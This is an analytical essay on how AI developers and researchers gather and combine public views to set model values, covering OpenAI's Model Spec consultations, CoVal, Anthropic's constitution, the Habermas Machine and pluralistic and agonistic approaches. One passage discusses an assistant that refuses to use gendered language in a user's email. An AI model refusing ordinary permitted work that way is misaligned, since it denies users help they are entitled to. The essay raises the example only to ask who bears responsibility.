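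The researchers used two methods to turn the gaps into proposed changes to the Spec. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested changes and kept those that brought the ranker closer to people's rankings. In the other, a researcher read the answers and wrote proposals, and a reasoning model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher caught points that the automated method missed, for example that people would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent. But a researcher could not read the answers of a much larger group so closely.

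OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, deferring others and setting some aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a secondary summary, reports that OpenAI agreed to let its models write political content for broad audiences but did not adopt proposals to allow erotica or political content tailored to particular audiences.

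OpenAI had a substantial reason for caution, because participants judged each reply in isolation. Someone who sees nothing wrong with one tailored political message may object to a system that writes millions of them. Participants also judged erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance on a chatbot. OpenAI could have raised these issues with the participants and asked again, but it didn't check the final proposals with them.

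The project therefore changed a document, and OpenAI did not report training a separate model to test the effect. The project also focused on preferences that participants shared. OpenAI acknowledges that some remaining disagreements are cultural divides where no single default will satisfy everyone, and suggests that it might later define several defaults for people with different values.

### Keeping conflicting criteria

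A few months later, OpenAI researchers returned to these disagreements in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which published the criteria that participants in the same study had used to judge replies. For each prompt, participants had rated six suggested criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"), and could add and rate their own. The cleaned data covered 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

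The researchers released two versions. The full version includes conflicting criteria. For a question about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, its criteria include both presenting the two sides and taking a clear, one-sided stance. The core version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. For this question, it keeps the balanced presentation and drops the one-sided stance. For a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted the reply to include Islamic context and others wanted no religious commentary. The core version includes neither request.

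Even the full version loses information about disagreement when the researchers turn it into a score. They multiply each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, then add up the results for the criteria that a reply meets. If eight people rate a criterion 10 and another eight rate it −10, the average is zero and the criterion has no effect, so a criterion that one person wrote and rated 5 would count for more.

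To test the scores, the researchers asked 982 people, including some from the original study, to rank new replies to 140 of the prompts. The typical participant preferred the higher-scoring of two replies a little over 60% of the time. The scores predicted the group's combined ranking better, matching it on about 75% of pairs.

The full and core versions did about equally well, and Hitzig and colleagues infer that the core version preserves most of the useful information. That holds for predicting the crowd's ranking or the average participant's choices, but neither test's results would change much if the core version lost the views of a small minority. The researchers say that the core version often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives. They used the scores to compare existing models, all of which scored above 50%, and present the scores as a diagnostic tool, not a target for models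 to maximise.

As models of people's views improve, developers could consult the models more often and people less. In a November 2026 study of AI agents that deliberate on people's behalf, most of the 746 participants preferred to take part themselves, which suggests that this shift would be unpopular. People can want a say even when an agent would represent them accurately, and taking part gives them a chance to change their minds.

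### Who decides now?

Public consultation has so far had a limited effect on the rules that leading developers use. Anthropic reported in its 2024 model card for Claude 3 that it had added one principle to Claude's constitution, on respect for disability rights, from the Collective Constitutional AI project. In January 2026 the company published a much longer constitution, which it did not write by public vote.

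The Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports that more than a dozen people outside Anthropic reviewed the company's 84-page constitution. They included Jonathan Zittrain and Jordi Weinstock of Harvard, a California judge and a Vatican official. Zittrain said Anthropic had been open that the document is not a constitution in the legal sense, "flowing from the governed". Outside reviewers can find mistakes and bring expertise that a random sample of the public would lack, but they can't show what the public thinks, and Anthropic decides what to do with their comments.

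In *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, Carlsmith (2026) explains that an AI constitution is more important for creating and grading training data than for giving the model instructions. Carlsmith helped write Claude's constitution but was speaking only for himself. He also argues that publishing a constitution lets people see what a company is trying to do, react, and hold the company to account. This gives the public a role after the drafting, but the company still decides which reactions count.

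In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to develop ways of collecting public input, and many of them found that public opinion changes frequently, as The Decoder reports. A single survey can therefore go out of date. In February 2025 OpenAI described pilot studies with about a thousand people and said it wanted much broader public input.

Staff still control the document. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose changes and that people from several departments approve the final text. Public feedback is one source of updates, alongside internal problems, policy decisions and new products. OpenAI says it has made many changes in response to feedback from forms, published criticism and its own consultations. However, it said in 2025 that public input was less likely to change rules with more authority, which users can't override.

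OpenAI announced the latest revision of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The revision reorganises the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model within the limits set by both.

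The revision also leaves some disagreements to individual users. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed most of its detailed style guidance because preferences vary with language, culture and the individual. Objectivity remains a firmer default. Users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one just because it predicts they want it.

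OpenAI invited people to comment on the new values and the trade-offs between them. An open invitation can bring in objections that nobody at the company anticipated, but respondents choose themselves, so their comments can't show how widely others share a view. Commenting on a trade-off is also hard without seeing how the rules resolve it. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they give little guidance on difficult cases.

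Even if the public wrote a rule, a model might not follow it. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI's models don't yet fully reflect the revised Spec. Neerav Kingsland of Anthropic told the Harvard audience that Claude does not always follow its constitution.

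## Should disagreement be resolved before it reaches the model?

When Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the public, they mostly kept the views people already shared. Some researchers would rather train models on what people come to agree on after discussing their differences. Others want models to represent the disagreement, to keep it open to challenge, or to follow norms that people can accept while still disagreeing.

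The right approach may depend on what the system does. An assistant asked about euthanasia can report several views, but a system with one kidney to allocate has to choose a patient.

### Seeking agreement through discussion

Discussion can change people's answers before anyone combines them, which no voting rule can do. If people disagree because they haven't heard each other's reasons, talking first might resolve the disagreement.

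The Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind, puts this idea into practice. It takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, report experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. Groups of about five considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, without speaking to one another directly:

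1. Each person privately writes a short opinion.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each person would rank them, and a voting rule combines the predictions to select the most promising.
3. Participants rank the selected statements themselves, then privately criticise the winner.
4. The system drafts revised statements using the criticisms. Participants rank these too, and finally choose between the first winner and the revised one.

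The researchers used a voting rule that near-copies of a statement can't upset, unlike the Borda count behind standard training.

In one experiment, a member of each group wrote a statement to compete with the machine's, with a bonus for winning. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human writers had some training but weren't professional mediators, and outside raters saw no difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summarised the group's opinions. Participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 64–68% of the time, so the criticisms seem to have helped.

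People's views also moved closer together. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement didn't increase in groups that only read each other's opinions, so the mediated statements probably caused the increase. An exploratory analysis found similar movement when a human mediator's statement won, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on AI.

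### Does endorsement mean the conflict has gone?

The researchers' surveys suggest that disagreement often hasn't been resolved. Participants reported no change of view in 60.3% of rounds, and said they had moved closer to the group in 30.1%. Yet in 66.6% of rounds they said the group's statement expressed their current view better than their original opinion did. So in at least a quarter of rounds, people reported an unchanged view and still preferred the group's wording. The group's statement may have been better written, or broad enough to suit people who still disagreed.

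The measure of agreement also counts only which side people are on, not their reasons or how strongly they feel. And some disagreements persisted. In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to match the UK population, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, but opinion on Brexit didn't change.

Tessler and colleagues accept that people may endorse a statement as the outcome of a fair process, a "settled disagreement", without fully agreeing with it. Such an endorsement could be enough for a group that has to act together. But a developer who trained a model only on endorsed statements would teach it the shared wording and might leave out the disagreement that remains.

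*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes Volpe's objection to aiming for consensus, which is that Habermas never said deliberation should be organised to produce it. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, reply that common ground can include statements such as "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". This is a good reply, and such statements would be much more useful for training. However, the system selects statements it predicts participants will endorse, so it will name a disagreement only if participants like statements that do.

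Minorities did have some influence. They made up 29% of a divided group on average, and in the researchers' text analysis their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statement and 36% in the revised one. Minorities could lose influence in larger groups. The 2026 paper suggests splitting 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, then combining the results in two further stages. People could inspect the statements at every stage, but a view held by one person at each table could disappear in the first stage, even though 100 people hold it.

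The people who take part in deliberation may also be unrepresentative. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people, especially AI sceptics, were less willing to take part when AI facilitated the deliberation. A group that reached agreement with AI facilitation could therefore be missing some of the people most likely to disagree.

### Asking which value is wiser

The Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organisation, looks for agreement about values instead of policies. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) proposes collecting people's values as short descriptions called values cards. Participants then judge whether one card is wiser than another in a particular context. Each judgment becomes an arrow from the less wise value to the wiser one, and the arrows form a "moral graph".

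Suppose a terminally ill person asks an assistant about euthanasia. One card might describe respecting the person's decision, and another might describe helping them understand what led to it. People who disagree about euthanasia could still agree that the second card is wiser, and that agreement would give a developer guidance that a vote on euthanasia couldn't.

But if the cards were about the sanctity of life and control over one's own death, religious and secular participants might draw arrows in opposite directions. The developer would then have to count arrows, and the majority's arrows could form a cycle, as majority votes can. Supporters can fairly reply that the graph at least shows where this happens, and that asking about narrow contexts may make it less common.

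### Representing the range of views

Advocates of pluralistic alignment doubt that developers should try to remove such conflicts. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026), drawing on work by Sorensen and colleagues, defines the aim as representing and handling multiple, possibly conflicting value systems within one AI system. A model can do this by presenting the range of reasonable answers, adapting to the user, or giving each answer as often as the population does. The best argument for this approach is that some values can't be measured on a common scale, so merging them may produce a position nobody holds.

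Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, go further and treat preserving human variation as an end in itself. This is a stronger claim than pluralism requires, because a developer can respect people who disagree without valuing the disagreement for its own sake. If people change their minds for good reasons after a discussion, it's hard to see what they have lost.

*Generative Social Choice* (2023) describes a process that turns many free-form opinions into a short list of statements, called a slate. A language model predicts how much each participant would agree with any statement and writes new statements for groups of participants. A voting rule then selects a slate that represents the population proportionally.

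Justified representation is one standard of proportionality. If a slate of five statements represents 100 people, the standard requires that in any group of 20 who would all approve the same statement, at least one person approves something on the slate. This is a weak guarantee, since the other 19 may approve nothing on it. Stronger versions exist, but Collective Constitutional AI offered no comparable guarantee, because it dropped any statement that clearly divided its two opinion groups.

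The length of the slate also determines which minorities get this protection, even if choosing it looks like a layout decision. A group of 25 is protected with five statements but not with three, because the threshold rises to a third of the population.

The follow-up, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), presents a working system called PROSE. It uses GPT-4o and is easy to apply because it needs only the desired slate length and some text about each person. Its fairness in practice depends on how well the model predicts what people would approve of. Tessler and colleagues warn that such predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English. Letting participants see and correct the predictions about them, as they suggest for the Habermas Machine, would also help with PROSE.

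A more basic objection is that a model can represent everyone on average without showing anyone the disagreement. Suppose an assistant defends legal euthanasia in 60% of conversations and opposes it in 40%, matching the public exactly. Someone who asks once will hear only one side. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that conflicts of value should be visible in the interaction, and that no property of the overall distribution of answers guarantees this. Pluralists can answer that showing each person the full slate of views meets this requirement, though sampling one view at a time does not.

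### Keeping the conflict in the open

The political theorist Chantal Mouffe is suspicious of consensus for a different reason. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) summarises her theory of agonistic pluralism, or agonism, which holds that democratic politics always involves conflict and that consensus without exclusion is impossible. Mouffe argues that democracy should turn enemies into adversaries, who accept each other as legitimate and share democratic principles but disagree about what those principles mean. By this standard, the constitution from Collective Constitutional AI can mislead, because it looks like common ground to anyone who doesn't know which statements the researchers left out.

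Several authors apply agonism to AI. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) uses Mouffe's work to question whether a language model can ever be neutral. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* objects that deliberative approaches tend to overlook organised factions competing for power. This is a fair criticism of the Habermas Machine experiments, in which participants had little to gain from misstating their views. Tessler and colleagues themselves ask whether people would take part in good faith if the political stakes were real.

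There are also practical proposals, such as contestable AI, which lets people who are subject to a system question its outputs and lets humans step in to correct errors. *Agonistic Image Generation* (2025) reports that an image generator prompted critical reflection when its interface confronted users with competing interpretations. But users who understand the dispute better may still have no power to change the system's default.

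The main difficulty with agonism is that a developer can't use it to decide what the system should do now. Keeping decisions permanently open to challenge may also favour people with the time and organisation to keep complaining. Mouffe requires adversaries to share democratic principles, so agonism excludes some people too.

An agonist can reply that exclusion is acceptable if it happens openly and people can challenge it. On this view, a developer may choose a default but shouldn't describe it as everyone's, and should say who chose it, who objected and how to get it changed. I find this more convincing as a condition on the other approaches than as a replacement for them.

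### Agreeing on norms for a role

People who disagree about other things can sometimes agree on how a system should do its job. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that developers who combine people's preferences confuse what people want overall with their judgments about particular norms. Someone may want euthanasia to remain illegal and still think a medical information service should describe the law accurately. The paper therefore proposes aligning many systems, each with the norms people agree it should follow, instead of aligning one powerful system with everyone's preferences.

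Gabriel (2020) argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that the central task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than the true moral principles. Gabriel and Keeling (2025) developed the idea of alignment as the fair treatment of claims. For example, a user has a claim to help, and other people have a claim to protection from harm.

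This approach also addresses the worry that developers impose their values. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) gives the example of an assistant that refuses to use gendered language in someone's email. The paper argues that if this is coercion, the organisation that set the constraint is mainly responsible, not the AI. Whether it is coercion depends partly on background conditions, such as the user's alternatives. A user who can easily switch to another assistant has much less to complain about.

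People may also disagree about the norms. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, quote a participant who advises someone considering an abortion to seek help from people "who will not push you into anything". Many people on both sides could accept that as a norm for an adviser. But the participant also says that what the person wants matters most, and someone who believes abortion is gravely wrong would reject that.

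Agreed norms also leave much to the discretion of whoever applies them. Buyl and colleagues warn of "alignment-washing", in which a list of principles makes a process look more ethical than it is because annotators have much unexamined discretion. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* adds that this discretion shows up in the replies a model gives after release, so an audit of a fixed set of texts can miss it. Defenders of role-based norms can accept both points and test the norms on the replies users receive.

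### Reporting views and acting on them

| Approach | Asked about euthanasia | Allocating one kidney |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement through discussion | Explain what a group agreed on and where it stayed divided | Apply a rule that came out of public discussion |
| Representing the range | Present the main views | Give each view some influence on the rule, or draw one at random |
| Agonism | Present the views as rivals and disclose who set the default | Apply a rule, publish the objections and allow appeals |
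| Norms for a role | Inform accurately without pushing the person | Apply principles that patients could accept even when they lose |

The four approaches lead to similar replies on euthanasia. Conitzer and colleagues suggest producing such a reply by selecting several answers with a voting rule and listing them together. But this works only while the user wants information. If the user asks for help applying for assisted death, the assistant has to help or decline, and a balanced list of views does neither. Role-based norms are more useful here because they can specify what a medical or legal assistant owes someone who may be in distress.

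When patients compete for a donated kidney, some of them must go without. Tessler and colleagues recount how the United States changed its kidney allocation system after people objected that it might treat older patients and some demographic groups unfairly. Patients, experts and advocates took part in repeated consultations, which produced an algorithm that weighs ten variables. Doctors and patient groups praised the result, but the process took 20 years.

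This history is good evidence that discussion can produce a rule people accept, but not that they came to agree about who deserves a kidney. A rule with ten variables can give weight to several moral views, which seems better than drawing a view at random for each organ, because a random draw would treat similar patients differently. But someone still has to set the weights, and changing them will change who gets a kidney.

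Agreeing to look for acceptable principles doesn't settle how much weight each consideration should get. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) assumes that the goal is mutual benefit, but lists alternatives, including total benefit and principles that nobody could reasonably reject. In one contested pair from the kidney study, the first patient would gain more years of life, but the second had waited longer. Counting only years of life gained would favour the first, though the second might reasonably object that waiting should count.

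Xu and colleagues suggest recording dissent alongside the decision. This wouldn't help the patient who lost out, but reviewers could consider the objections next time.

The two cases suggest keeping disagreement in the data and resolving it only when a system has to act. A developer who keeps the conflicting answers can still derive a single rule from them, but an assistant trained only on that rule may present a contested question as settled.

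### Which views may be left out, and who decides?

A view can be unfit to act on and still be worth reporting. Suppose some respondents want to give kidneys to one race before another. The allocation system should ignore that preference, because the patients it would put last have no reason to accept such a rule. An assistant explaining the history of transplant discrimination may still need to describe it. But the assistant shouldn't present a false factual claim, such as a respondent's belief that euthanasia is legal somewhere it isn't, as one side of a debate.

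Disputes about age are harder. Some people think it is unfair to rank older patients lower on the list, and others think it is unfair to ignore how many years a patient would gain. A developer can't exclude either view as unreasonable without taking a side.

Developers can also exclude views while claiming to clean data. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether corrections for people's biases could become a way to remove inconvenient feedback. A developer could, for example, dismiss an unwelcome answer as a non-attitude. Applying the same exclusion test to answers on every side, and publishing how many answers it removed from each, would make such dismissals easier to detect.

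Conitzer and colleagues suggest that dedicated representatives could speak for small children and animals, who never get to answer for themselves. They also discuss building separate systems for groups that disagree, but note that this could divide people unnecessarily and wouldn't suit a government that needs one system for everyone.

Design choices that look neutral can exclude people. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Palomo Hernández's argument that training data, optimisation targets and aggregation methods contain assumptions about what deliberation is for. A developer who makes these choices therefore influences the result before anyone votes.

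Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes that 100 randomly selected Americans train for three months and then choose three AI constitutions. Companies, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures could submit candidates. Companies would have to adopt one of the three to win federal contracts that required it, but could otherwise use their own.

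Choosing three constitutions instead of one would preserve some disagreement, and the council's members would be chosen by lottery rather than by an AI company. But the signature requirement would exclude small groups without organisation or money, and a random draw of 100 people has about a 13% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 2% of the population. The council would therefore need to hear from people outside it, especially those a proposed constitution would affect most.
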